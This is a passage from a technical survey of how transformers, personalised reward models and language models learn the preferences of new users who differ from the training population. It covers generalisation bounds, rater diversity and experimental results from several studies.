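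Training on exactly the population the model will serve is not always best. When training tasks were few, Letey and colleagues got lower errors by using a training distribution that was more concentrated in its main directions than the test distribution was. The model learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. Too much concentration raised the errors again, and the advantage faded as the number of tasks grew. With data from only a few hundred people, a developer might therefore get better average results by concentrating on the main differences between users, although the model would probably do worse for users who differ in other ways.

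How quickly the distribution tails off matters as well. Azizian and Hasan prove an upper limit on how far an ideal Bayesian predictor's posterior is from the true task after *T* examples. Its leading term is proportional to

log(1 / π(θ)) / *T*

where π(θ) is the prior density at the true task θ. If that density is zero, the error no longer has to vanish as examples accumulate.

A heavy-tailed distribution of bluntness hinders learning about moderately unusual users but greatly helps with very unusual ones. We can see this by comparing a bell curve with a Student's *t* distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same variance of 1. At *b* = 2, log(1/π) is 2.9 for the bell curve and 3.7 for the *t* distribution, so the bell curve has the lower limit. At *b* = 3, the *t* distribution's limit is slightly lower (5.1 against 5.4), and at *b* = 6 it is much lower (7.7 against 18.9).

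Experiments with trained transformers support this. Azizian and Hasan trained them on weighted-sum tasks drawn from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then tested them on tasks increasingly far from the centre. When every training sequence had a new task, light tails gave the lowest errors for small shifts and heavy tails for large ones. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when the researchers limited the number of training tasks, because a small sample contains few extreme tasks and the model learns little about handling them. A developer therefore can't make a model work well for extreme users by recruiting only a handful of them.

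The number of tasks required also depends on how much the items in a sequence influence one another. When Azizian and Hasan cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 in one set of experiments, the error tripled for sequences with a long memory and barely changed for those with a short one. Conversations presumably have a longer memory than lists of separate choices, so a model may need training data from more users to learn to adapt from conversations.

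### What guarantees exist when new users differ

For new users who differ from the training population, some results put a limit on the error. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence, χ². If *p* is the share of a kind of task in training and *q* its share at test time, then χ² + 1 is the sum of *q*² / *p* over all kinds. Their bound on a trained transformer's extra error has the form

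4*R* × √((χ² + 1) × *s*) + 2 × (error of the ideal Bayesian predictor)

Here *R* limits the size of the predictions, and *s* is how far the transformer falls short of the ideal predictor on its own training distribution. Only the square-root term depends directly on χ², and a larger transformer with more training data can make that term as small as desired. For the functions considered, the ideal predictor's error shrinks as examples accumulate, at a rate that even a method designed with full knowledge of the test tasks could not improve on. The guarantee holds for every test distribution within a fixed divergence of the training tasks of the same difficulty.

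If all the new users are of a kind that made up 1 percent of training, χ² + 1 is 100 and its square root is 10. For a kind that made up one in a million, the square root is 1,000, and keeping the bound the same would require *s* to be 10,000 times smaller. If the kind was absent from training, *p* is zero and the bound is infinite. Ma and colleagues note that fine-tuning may still be useful when the test tasks are outside the support of the training distribution.

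Ma and colleagues' transformer succeeds by approximating a Bayesian predictor, while Raventós and colleagues' transformer succeeded by departing from one. The difference comes from the training data. Ma and colleagues assume that every training sequence uses a newly drawn task, so the ideal predictor already covers the whole task distribution and there is no short list of tasks to memorise.

The Wasserstein bound that Liu and colleagues derive can remain finite for users absent from the training population. It depends on the distance between the old and new tasks, and requires the model's predictions to change smoothly with the evidence. In the bluntness example, the distance from a bell-shaped training population to a group of new users at *b* = 3 is about 3, and it would be almost the same if the training population had stopped at 2.5. The Wasserstein bound thus hardly distinguishes a rare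 user from an absent one at the same distance, whereas the chi-squared bound depends entirely on how common that kind of user was in training. Neither bound shows how large the error will be, but together they suggest that an absent user close to the training population may be better off than a very distant one who belongs to it.

### Putting a different prior in the prompt

All these methods fix the prior during training. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, train a transformer to take its prior from the prompt. Each prompt starts with datasets from other tasks, marked as background, followed by a few examples of the target task. For a new user, the background could be the histories of several people from the same community. The researchers suggest using the records of similar patients to inform predictions about a new one.

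During training, both the tasks and the population they were drawn from changed from prompt to prompt, so the transformer learned to infer a population from the background data. In the main experiments, it received 20 background datasets of 50 examples each. Its predictions for weighted-sum tasks closely matched an explicit Bayesian calculation given the same information. Tests also confirmed that it treated the background as information about the population and did not simply pool it with the examples of the new task. On yes-or-no tasks, the background clearly helped when there were 5 examples of the new task, but with 20, a transformer without background data did about as well.

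The method also worked for some populations outside its training range. With few examples of the new task, it even did better on them than the explicit calculation, whose prior over populations was wrong and could not change. But the method now has a prior over populations instead of users, and that prior still depends on training. A transformer trained only on nearly bell-shaped populations could handle moderately heavy tails. It could handle the heaviest tails, where the variance or even the mean is undefined, only if training had included similar ones.

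In a test on real temperature records, adding two background datasets reduced a transformer's test error when training covered all of 2019, and still helped on data from 2020. In another version, the transformer was trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half. The background data improved its predictions for the last two weeks of June, which the researchers used for validation, but raised the mean squared error for July to December from 0.007 to 1.254. The transformer had learned to rely on connections between datasets that held in one season but not the other. A developer who tested a similar method only on people much like the training users could see an improvement and miss a serious failure for everyone else.

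### How far the comparison with people holds

Apart from the temperature records, these experiments use artificial tasks, mostly ones that share a single form. In Raventós and colleagues' set-up, everyone's ratings are weighted sums of the same eight properties, and only the weights differ. A method that estimates the eight weights from examples works for every possible user, including one unlike anyone in training, so a general solution exists for the transformer to learn. If people's preferences had this form, training on varied users could teach a model to learn about almost anyone. The next section covers reward models that make this assumption.

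Human values may not all have the same form. Two people may weigh the same considerations differently, but one may also recognise a consideration that the other doesn't, or treat as an absolute rule what the other treats as one factor among many. Going from one person to the other is then more like going from lines to waves, where transformers did poorly, than like going to another point on a sphere. Some preferences probably do share one form. For example, how blunt or long answers should be is a matter of degree, and almost everyone has some preference about it.

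The researchers also defined the space in which the experiments took place, so they knew that a cap of 120 degrees left out 6 percent of the sphere and could test the model on exactly that part. Nobody has defined a comparable space of human values, so a developer can't say what fraction of it the training users cover or which side of a threshold a model is on. Raventós and colleagues describe a similar problem with language, where it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

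The thresholds do not transfer to people. A dataset such as PRISM has far fewer users than the 16,000 or more tasks that the larger transformer needed to learn eight weights. But that transformer saw thousands of different example sequences from each task, which made the tasks easier to memorise. A real user typically contributes one short history, which makes the user harder to memorise but also gives the model much less data for learning a general method.

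New users also supply less evidence than the examples in Raventós and colleagues' tasks. The first example in those tasks carries about 2.5 bits of information about the weights, because noise makes up only 3 percent of the variation in the outputs. In the running example, a new user's first choice between two answers carries about 0.1 bits about whether they are blunt. Even a model that had learned a perfectly general method would have to rely heavily on its prior for the first few dozen choices, so broad training would help most with users who stay long enough to make more choices than that.

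Researchers could adapt Goddard and colleagues' experiment to people. They would remove one kind of user from a preference dataset, such as everyone who wants much blunter answers than average, and train models on increasingly varied selections of the remaining users. If the models trained on more varied users were better at learning the omitted users' preferences from those users' choices, varied training would have let them learn beyond their prior, at least for that kind of preference.

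## Which new users a shared set of preference features can describe

Much of the work on personalised reward models assumes that everyone's preferences have the same form and differ only in a few numbers. Barreto and colleagues write the reward that an answer *y* to a prompt *x* gives a user as

reward = *w*₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*x*, *y*)

Each φ is a reward feature, such as how blunt the answer is, and each *w* is how much this user cares about it. A network learns the features and every rater's weights together from the raters' choices, so nobody has to name the features and raters don't have to explain their taste. Fitting a new user's weights is then a logistic regression, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

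Two other groups proposed nearly the same model in 2025, under the names LoRe and PReF. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes LoRe as starting from an existing reward model that represents each answer as a long list of numbers. Training selects a few directions in the space of these lists to serve as the features.

### What the raters' choices can teach

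Suppose answers differ in how blunt they are, how short they are, and whether they cite sources. One rater cares only about bluntness, with weights (2, 0, 0), and another cares only about shortness, with weights (0, 2, 0). A newcomer who wants blunt but long answers has weights (2, −2, 0). No rater disliked short answers, but the model can still fit the newcomer's weights because it has features for both bluntness and shortness.

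A second newcomer has the weights (0, 0, 2) and cares only about sources. None of the raters cared about sources, so the model could not have improved its training predictions by learning a feature for them. If two answers are equally blunt and long, this user picks the one with sources 88 percent of the time, but the model predicts 50 percent, however many of the user's choices it is given.

Length may again substitute for sources. If the answer with sources is the longer one in 80 percent of pairs, the user picks the longer answer 73 percent of the time. A model that relies on length therefore predicts that the user will choose the shorter answer 27 percent of the time, even when that answer has the sources and the true rate is still 88 percent.

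A model can also fail to separate two features that the raters did care about. If three raters have the weights (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), each weights bluntness and shortness equally, and a single feature for curtness predicts all their choices. That feature cannot describe a newcomer who wants blunt but long answers. If bluntness and shortness vary independently and to the same degree across answers, curtness does not help predict which answer this person will choose. One more rater with the weights (1, −1, 0) could help the model separate the two features, but a thousand more like the first three would not.

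Weighted sums can also describe users who want a particular degree of something. Let *x* be how blunt an answer is, and suppose a user who wants bluntness *b* gives it the reward −(*x* − *b*)². This expands to 2*bx* − *x*², minus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. So the features *x* and *x*², with weights 2*b* and −1, can describe every such user. A model could learn both features from raters at *b* = −1 and *b* = 1, then describe a new user at *b* = 3 by setting the first weight to 6. The model can therefore describe an extreme user even if no rater was extreme, provided that the training answers included some very blunt ones. Otherwise the network would have to extrapolate its features to answers unlike any in its training data.

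### More raters or more ratings

A developer with a fixed budget can ask a few people for many ratings or many people for a few. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this decision. Let *m* be the number of raters, drawn at random from the population of users, and *n* the number of ratings from each. For a given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between its average loss on the training ratings and its average loss over the whole population is at most

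(1 / 3*m*) × [*g* + √(*g*² + 18*gm*(*A*/*n* + *B*))], where *g* = ln(2/δ)

*A* is how much the loss varies across one user's choices, and *B* is how much the average loss varies between users. Increasing *n*, the number of ratings per person, reduces only the term with *A*. The bound then approaches a fixed value above zero, because a thousand ratings from one person reveal little about anyone else. Increasing *m*, the number of users, shrinks the whole bound toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√*m*, even with one rating each.

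For illustration, take a loss between 0 and 1, with *A* = 0.04, *B* = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence:

| Raters | Ratings from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |

The first three rows all use 1,000 ratings. The last row shows that unlimited ratings from the same 100 people would be less useful than one rating each from 1,000 people. In practice, a developer would want more than one rating per person, since a single choice provides very little information about that rater's weights.

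A second version of the bound applies to the model that training selects. It adds a term for flexibility, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinct models that training could choose from. A personalised model can reach a lower loss than any single model when users disagree, but when they all agree, the flexibility doesn't help and the personalised model may need more data than a single model for everyone.

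The bound applies to the average over users, so it guarantees little for a user of a rare type. It also relies on random sampling, which easily misses small groups. If 1 percent of users are of some type, a random sample of 60 raters has a 55 percent chance of including none of them. With 300 raters, the chance falls to 5 percent.

### How many choices a newcomer has to make

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users to control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, average word length, share of vowels, share of adverbs, amount of alliteration, and share of words that were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, with equal strength, so there were 2^13, or 8,192, possible users. A user always chose the answer with the higher total score across the 13 properties.

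The model was a small one, Google's Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, and it learned its own features from the choices without seeing the 13 properties. In the standard set-up, 60 raters labelled about 61,000 pairs of answers between them, and each user liked any given property with probability 0.7. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users and predicted their choices on other pairs. A version with 32 learned features gave these results:

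| Choices from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Specifying one of these users takes 11.5 bits on average, and a choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so five choices are unlikely to be enough. But an ordinary reward model with no personalisation scored 62.6 percent in the same set-up, so new users would have been better off with that model until they had made more than five choices.

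This is probably because the regression has no prior. Its loss contains no term that pulls a new user's weights toward the population average, so a few choices can move them far in the wrong direction. A starting point learned from all the raters, like the one in Cai and colleagues' method, should reduce this problem. *Aplaud* (2026), which fits a small set of parameters to each user, reports the same problem on two other datasets. With only a tenth of each user's data, its accuracy fell from 68.4 to 63.3 percent on one and from 79.4 to 69.1 percent on the other. In both cases, a fine-tuned model without personalisation was more accurate.

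More raters improved the predictions for new users, as the bound suggests. Greater disagreement among users made the ordinary reward model much worse but hardly affected an adaptive one with at least 32 features. Barreto and colleagues also had two larger Gemma models write 40 answers to each prompt, and had each reward model pick the best one for a user who had made 30 choices. The users preferred the adaptive model's pick more often, and its lead grew with the number of answers available.

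Another comparison shows why training has to keep each rater's choices separate. The researchers took the ordinary reward model, which had learned 1,024 internal features from everyone's pooled choices, and fitted new weights on those features for each new user. With ten choices per user, this scored 62.9 percent, practically the same as no personalisation. They conclude that features learned from pooled choices don't capture the differences between users. It's also possible that the useful features were there but couldn't be found, because ten choices can't determine 1,024 weights. Training on separate raters helps in either case, because it leaves only a few dozen features on which people are known to differ.

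### When the raters are not like the users

In most of these tests, the raters and the new users came from the same population. In one test, Barreto and colleagues instead fixed the new users' probability of liking each property at 0.65 and varied the raters' probability. The mismatch lowered the accuracy of both models, but the ordinary reward model lost much more accuracy.

This result is encouraging for users whose tastes are rare among the raters, but it doesn't apply to users whose tastes are absent. Every simulated user liked or disliked each of the 13 properties, so the mismatch changed only how common each taste was. Even if the raters had liked each property with probability 0.9, about 6 of the 60 would have disliked any given one, and the model could have learned from them that people differ on it. To test users with absent tastes, the researchers would have needed a property that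 no rater cared about.

Barreto and colleagues came a little closer in a further experiment that used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for people, 8 for one dataset and 10 for another. They trained on all but one, then adapted to the one left out using 50 of its choices. Because the stand-ins agreed on most pairs, they kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. The adaptive model matched or clearly beat the alternatives for most of the stand-ins. However, each reward model reflects the average taste of many people, so none is likely to be as unusual as an individual can be.

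### The same choices in a language model's prompt

Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of each user's choices to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to judge a new pair. The language models' accuracy was close to 50 percent, while the reward-feature model scored about 70 percent with the same ten choices. Both language models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

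The researchers suggest that the language models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement of which answer was better, and that judgement had little to do with features like the share of vowels. To check this, they created a user who always preferred the answer GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini agreed with this user 63.4 percent of the time without examples and 62.0 percent with ten, and GPT-4o agreed 63.9 percent of the time with ten. The models did better when the user's taste resembled their own, but the examples did not improve Gemini's score.

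The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. Its instructions were to act as an impartial judge, be as objective as possible, and use the earlier ratings to help understand the task. They did not include predicting what this particular person would choose. Following them closely would have justified disregarding one user's odd preferences.

Newer models still have trouble judging personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 percent in all three domains. Model size was a poor guide to performance. The InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters beat the 20-billion version in every domain.

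### Which differences the raters have to show

The example of the curt raters suggests that, in general, the raters' weights must vary in enough directions to reveal every feature that matters. Kang (2026) makes a condition of this kind precise in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. In each round of Kang's setting, a user sends a prompt, the model offers a few answers, the user picks one, and the model refits the shared features and all the users' weights. Kang measures failure by regret, the reward that users lose when the model's top-ranked answer is not their favourite.

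If two versions of the features differ only in a direction to which every user gives zero weight, all users' rewards are the same under both, and no number of choices can show which version is right. Kang's condition, decision-relevant user diversity, rules out differences that users' choices would barely reveal but that would still change which answer is best for somebody. It doesn't need to rule out differences that never change the best answer, because those don't matter.

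The condition is guaranteed to hold if the users' weights span every direction. To test this, we can multiply each weight in a user's list by every weight in the same list, including itself, and average the resulting tables of products over users. The weights span every direction if the averaged matrix has full rank. For the three curt raters, considering only bluntness and shortness, all four entries of the matrix are 2, so its rank is 1 and it fails the test. Adding the rater with weights (1, −1) changes the diagonal entries to 1.75 and the others to 1.25, which gives the matrix full rank.

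Kang proves that if the condition holds, a simple learner that always uses its current best estimates has a total regret below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. It makes nearly all its mistakes early. When learning is from stored choices, the number of choices needed to bring the expected regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a total regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This lower limit grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million, but it keeps growing as long as the learner runs.

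Kang ran a simulation with 10 users and 10 features. Regret accumulated early in the 400,000 rounds and then levelled off, as the first theorem predicts. The simulated users met the condition, so the result doesn't show what happens when a population doesn't meet it.

The theorems assume a finite set of users who all keep making choices, and they count regret only for those users, not for anyone who arrives after training. The theorems also assume that each user's favourite answer beats every other by at least a fixed margin. This excludes near ties, which must be common when two answers can differ by a single word. Finally, the theorems assume that each user's reward is an exact weighted sum of the shared features, which excludes any preference those features can't express.

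The margin also raises a doubt about the second theorem. Suppose two versions of the features give every user almost the same rewards, and each user's favourite answer leads by a fixed margin. The differences are then too small to change any user's favourite, so both versions recommend the same answers. It is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail under these assumptions, and Kang's theorem on stored choices assumes the margin but not the diversity condition.

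A newcomer may care most about the direction that all the existing users ignored, and then a model that serves everyone else perfectly can be useless to them. Diversity among raters may therefore matter more for newcomers than for the users in Kang's theorems. Full rank is also a weak requirement. If only one rater in a hundred has preferences that don't link bluntness with shortness, the matrix still has full rank, but the model can learn only from that person's choices that someone may want one without the other.

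### Limits on the weights

Some methods restrict the weights that a user can have. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a small number of prototypes, each a typical set of tastes. Every user is a mixture of these prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In one version, each user has an ideal point, and the closer an answer is to that point, the better it suits the user. A new user's ideal point must lie among the prototypes.

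The restriction lets the model learn a new user's preferences from few choices when the prototypes can describe that user. Chen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a simulated majority of users who preferred long summaries and a minority who preferred short ones. With two prototypes and ten choices from each new user, the method predicted 91.6 percent of new users' choices, compared with 92.8 percent for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method predicted about 55 percent for new users. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra error for new users, which has two main terms. One shrinks as the number of training users grows. The other is proportional to √(*K*/*m*), where *K* is the number of prototypes and *m* is now the number of choices by the new user, so a model with fewer prototypes needs fewer choices to keep this term small.

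However, the new users in the Reddit test were of the same two kinds as the training users, and the bound assumes that new users come from the training population. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not generalise to users outside the convex hull of the prototypes, the region that mixtures can reach. If the prototypes are at *b* = −1 and *b* = 2, the model can place our blunt user at 2 but not at 3. Training could put a prototype further out than any rater, but nothing in the loss requires it to. Chen and colleagues suggest continuing to train the prototypes as new users arrive, but leave that for later work.

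LoRe's weights must be non-negative and add up to one, which Barreto and colleagues describe as a slight loss of expressiveness. The loss is probably slight for an average user, but it can make an extreme user impossible to describe with any amount of evidence, when unrestricted weights would just need more of it. Unrestricted weights are easier to get wrong, though, when the user has made few choices. A prior that favours ordinary weights without forbidding others would be a compromise.

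### Allowing for uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticize these methods for giving each user a single set of weights, whether the user has made 3 choices or 300. Their method, variational reward factorization, represents a user as a bell curve in a space of tastes. Each choice produces a bell curve, and the method combines these curves so that more informative choices count for more. It then measures how far the result is from several shared taste profiles, which are also bell curves, and turns the distances into weights. If a user's weights are spread over profiles that disagree about a pair of answers, the model makes a more cautious prediction.

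The method correctly predicted 61.6 percent of new users' real choices in PRISM, compared with 60.2 percent for a single model used for everyone. Its confidence also matched its accuracy much more closely, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the single model. Fitting a new user took less than a thousandth of a second because the method needs no separate round of optimisation.

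Still, the weights again add up to one, so the method changes how sure the model is about a user but not which users it can describe. The uncertainty may also fail to show that a user fits none of the profiles. The formula that combines the bell curves makes the result narrower with each additional choice, even if that choice contradicts the earlier ones. After enough choices, the model could therefore become confident in its description of such a user, much as the Bayesian model in an earlier section became certain of the closest available type.

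### Room for one person's peculiarities

A third approach gives each user something that nobody else shares. Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, write a user's parameters as

parameters = *Uw* + *b*

Here *U* contains the directions that all users share and *w* holds this user's weights on them, as before. The list *b* (unrelated to bluntness) is a personal correction with only a few nonzero entries. Pal and colleagues argue that methods with only the shared part can't capture an individual's peculiarities, because they describe every user with the same few directions. For the newcomer who cares about sources, *b* could have a single nonzero entry, for sources, even though no rater cared about them.

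The correction has to be sparse because each user provides little data. A user who could differ from the others in all *d* parameters would need at least about *d* observations. Pal and colleagues prove that, with *r* shared directions and at most *k* personal entries, the number needed per user grows with the larger of *k* and *r*³ and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't depend on *d*. The total across all users must also be at least roughly proportional to *kdr*⁴.

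This is the only one of the three designs that makes some users absent from pretraining learnable, but the theorem's setting is very different from a chatbot's. The theorem covers linear prediction of numerical outcomes from random inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, and each outcome carries more information than a choice between two answers. It also requires a user's peculiarity to involve only a few of the features the model already uses. There is no reason to expect a language model to store "cites sources" in just one of its thousands of internal numbers. If the property is spread over hundreds of them, the correction is no longer sparse, and the user has to supply correspondingly more evidence.

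How well a model adapts to new users can also depend on how its shared components divide up the possible tastes. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models with several scoring components, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given prompt. With conventional training, the experts behaved much alike and the router used them almost equally. The researchers then added penalties for relying on many experts at once and for experts giving similar scores. When they adapted the router to new preferences with 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same architecture without the penalties. In another test, the version trained with penalties was 2 to 3 points less accurate on average preferences.

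In a model with unrestricted weights, mixing the features together doesn't change which users it can describe. For example, curtness and the difference between bluntness and shortness can describe the same users as bluntness and shortness. But if the weights must be positive and add up to one, as in these routers, any mixture of nearly identical experts gives nearly the same scores. Making the experts more distinct then lets the model describe a wider range of users without any new raters.

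### Whether personalised models beat a single one

Tests of these methods often use simulated users designed to differ sharply. On less artificial data, the methods do little or no better than a single model for everyone. According to Kang's summary of *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk and colleagues, 2025), models without personalisation often match or exceed personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers. Rezk and colleagues conclude that the field has been optimising measures that don't predict how well a system adapts to people in use.

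The experiments by Lee and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they ran them to show the benefits of a personalised method. On the version of PersonalLLM with the most diverse simulated users, the single model predicted 90.4 percent of choices. Four earlier personalised methods, including PAL, LoRe and PReF, scored between 86.6 and 89.0 percent, and only variational reward factorization did better than the single model, at 95.3. PReF reached 94.4 percent for users in its training data but only 81.1 percent for new ones. On PRISM, which uses real people, the single model scored 60.1 percent, and the earlier methods for which results are comparable scored between 59.2 and 60.8.

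One explanation is that the users in these datasets seldom disagree. If a single model can predict 90 percent of a supposedly diverse population's choices, the users must mostly want the same answers, and personalisation can improve only the remaining 10 percent. Averages also hide who benefits, since a method that greatly helped one user in twenty and slightly harmed the rest could look worse than no personalisation at all.

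The way developers collect ratings can also remove disagreement before training starts. Chen and colleagues point out that many datasets give raters strict rules for judging answers, so the choices reflect the rules more than the raters' own tastes. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images, their method could beat the previous best model with one prototype, meaning without personalisation. When they added colour filters to the images and simulated one group who liked red tones and another who liked blue, the personalised model reached 95.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a single model. If a rater dislikes blunt answers but follows a rule to reward directness, the data won't record that dislike, and the model can't learn from that rater a feature it would need to describe a new user with the same taste.

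## What language models learn from a new user's choices and words

A reward-feature model learns about a new user only from the user's choices. A language model can also use what the user says, for example that they want blunt answers. Choices are noisy evidence of preferences, and a model may give them too little weight. A statement can change a model's answers at once, but people can't always say what they want, and a model may take their words to mean what most people would mean by them.

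### Guessing a user's preferences before the first choice

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how well a language model can guess a new user's preferences before the user has chosen anything. Six of their seven datasets came from surveys with hypothetical options, such as a train, a car or a proposed high-speed line in Switzerland. The seventh recorded real trips by Londoners.

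The researchers gave the language model Qwen3-32B a short description of each user and asked it to state that person's trade-offs. For example, they asked how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, an extra minute counts as much against an option as an extra half franc. The researchers turned these answers into weights on price, travel time and other attributes, and used them as the centre of a bell-shaped prior. They then updated the prior with Bayes' rule after each choice the user made.

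They compared this prior with three alternatives. An uninformed prior had the same shape but was centred on zero, so it did not even assume that people prefer to pay less. A hierarchical Bayesian model used the choices of 284 to 1,204 other people in the same dataset to estimate the average preferences and how much people differ from them. With in-context learning, Qwen read the user's description and predicted the choices directly. The table shows the percentage of the user's choices that each method predicted correctly before seeing any of them.

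| Dataset | Uninformed prior | In-context learning | Language model's prior | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 47.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

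The language model's prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains slightly overstate its advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London data. The hierarchical model was more accurate than either on every dataset. Measured by log loss, the prior the language model learned from pretraining on an enormous amount of text was generally about as informative as a survey of 6 to 40 people.

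Most of that knowledge was about the task rather than the individual. When Arcanjo and colleagues removed the user's description, accuracy rose slightly on four of the datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only for credit cards. The description helped most in London, where it raised accuracy from 46.8 to 61.9 percent. The London descriptions included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household had a car, which directly affect how someone travels. Age and income seem to be much weaker clues to what a person wants.

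The two car surveys asked American and Chinese buyers the same questions, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether the language model predicts one population's preferences better. The model's prior closed 61 percent of the gap between the uninformed prior and the hierarchical model for the Americans, and 53 percent for the Chinese. By this measure, its predictions were only slightly worse for Chinese buyers. But its log loss for Chinese buyers was no better than the uninformed prior's, so its predictions for them were probably too confident.

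### How far the choices move the model

Once users began to choose, in-context learning fell further behind the Bayesian method on four of the seven datasets, trailing by up to 17 points. On the other three, it improved about as fast but from a lower starting point. Both methods had the same descriptions and saw the same choices, so on those four datasets the language model evidently failed to use all the information in them. Still, it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o in the ten-choice test in the previous section, where the examples seemed to make no difference. Arcanjo and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and larger models that reason before answering might learn more from the same choices.

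Another of their tests may help explain why the model learned so little. They asked it for a plausible range for each of the Swiss travellers' trade-offs and used the ranges to set the width of the prior. This prior was so narrow that its predictions barely improved as choices came in. They had to widen it about sixteenfold before its predictions improved as fast as those of their standard prior. Asking the model the same questions eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't work either, because the answers varied far less than real travellers do.

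A prior that is too narrow causes especially large errors for an extreme user. In the bluntness example, four signals were enough to halve the expected gap between the estimate and the truth. With a prior sixteen times too narrow, this would take 1,024 signals, because the number needed grows with the square of the narrowing. After ten signals of the right kind from the user at *b* = 3, the estimate would be about 0.03, which is close to average, whereas a prior of the right width would give 2.1.

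How widely people differ also mattered on the other datasets. Before any choices, the language model's prior was less accurate than the hierarchical one mainly because its centre was wrong. As choices accumulated, the main problem became its shape, which assumed that people vary equally and independently on every attribute. A prior combining the language model's centre with the hierarchical model's shape learned faster on six of the seven datasets. By the last choice, it was within about a point of the hierarchical model on four of them.

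Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching, and the models became better at updating on users' preferences. A model trained this way presumably learns the assistant's prior as well as how it updates. If that prior excludes some type of user, a model that imitated the assistant perfectly would, like the assistant, settle on the closest type the prior includes.

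Changing the instructions in the prompt takes less computation than changing the weights, but it seems to achieve less. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* describes a system that turns each user's history into a short written profile. The researchers started with a handwritten instruction for the profiles, had a language model revise it repeatedly using one group of users, and kept the version that worked best for a separate validation group. They then tested that version on two tasks, predicting how a user would categorise an item and how a user would rate one, with 200 new users in each.

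The revised instruction did no better than the original or than an instruction developed on scrambled data, in which each user's profile came from somebody else's history. For ratings, the best method was to put the user's most relevant past ratings in the prompt, which gave an average error 0.175 points lower than the profiles did. A list of past ratings shows exactly how generous someone is with high scores, which a summary can easily lose.

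The researchers attribute the failure to the score that guided the revisions, which hardly changed when they scrambled the histories. In the categorisation task, the difference was 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to 11.7. They conclude that the score carried no usable information about adapting to users. But with only 30 validation users, the interval includes a substantial effect. This search could not find a better instruction, though one with many more users might.

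### Building a prior from earlier users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested a system that starts with no data about anyone and learns a prior from the people it serves. Each of 350 simulated students asked a tutor 24 questions. For each question, the system picked two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the student chose between two answers, one in each style. A separate Bayesian model did the learning, and the language model only wrote the answers.

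The researchers scored each method by how well the answers it showed suited the student. Showing random styles scores 0, and always showing the student's two best styles would score 100. They tested three groups of students: one built from eight distinct profiles, one in which every student had a different combination of traits, and one in which students also had personal quirks.

| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
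|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Start from the average student | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Puech and colleagues' method | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best simple rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

When students came from eight distinct profiles, starting from the average student worked worse than starting with no information about other students. Puech and colleagues suggest that this starting point pulled estimates toward an average that fitted the students poorly. When students' traits were combined freely, starting from the average worked much better than learning about each student separately.

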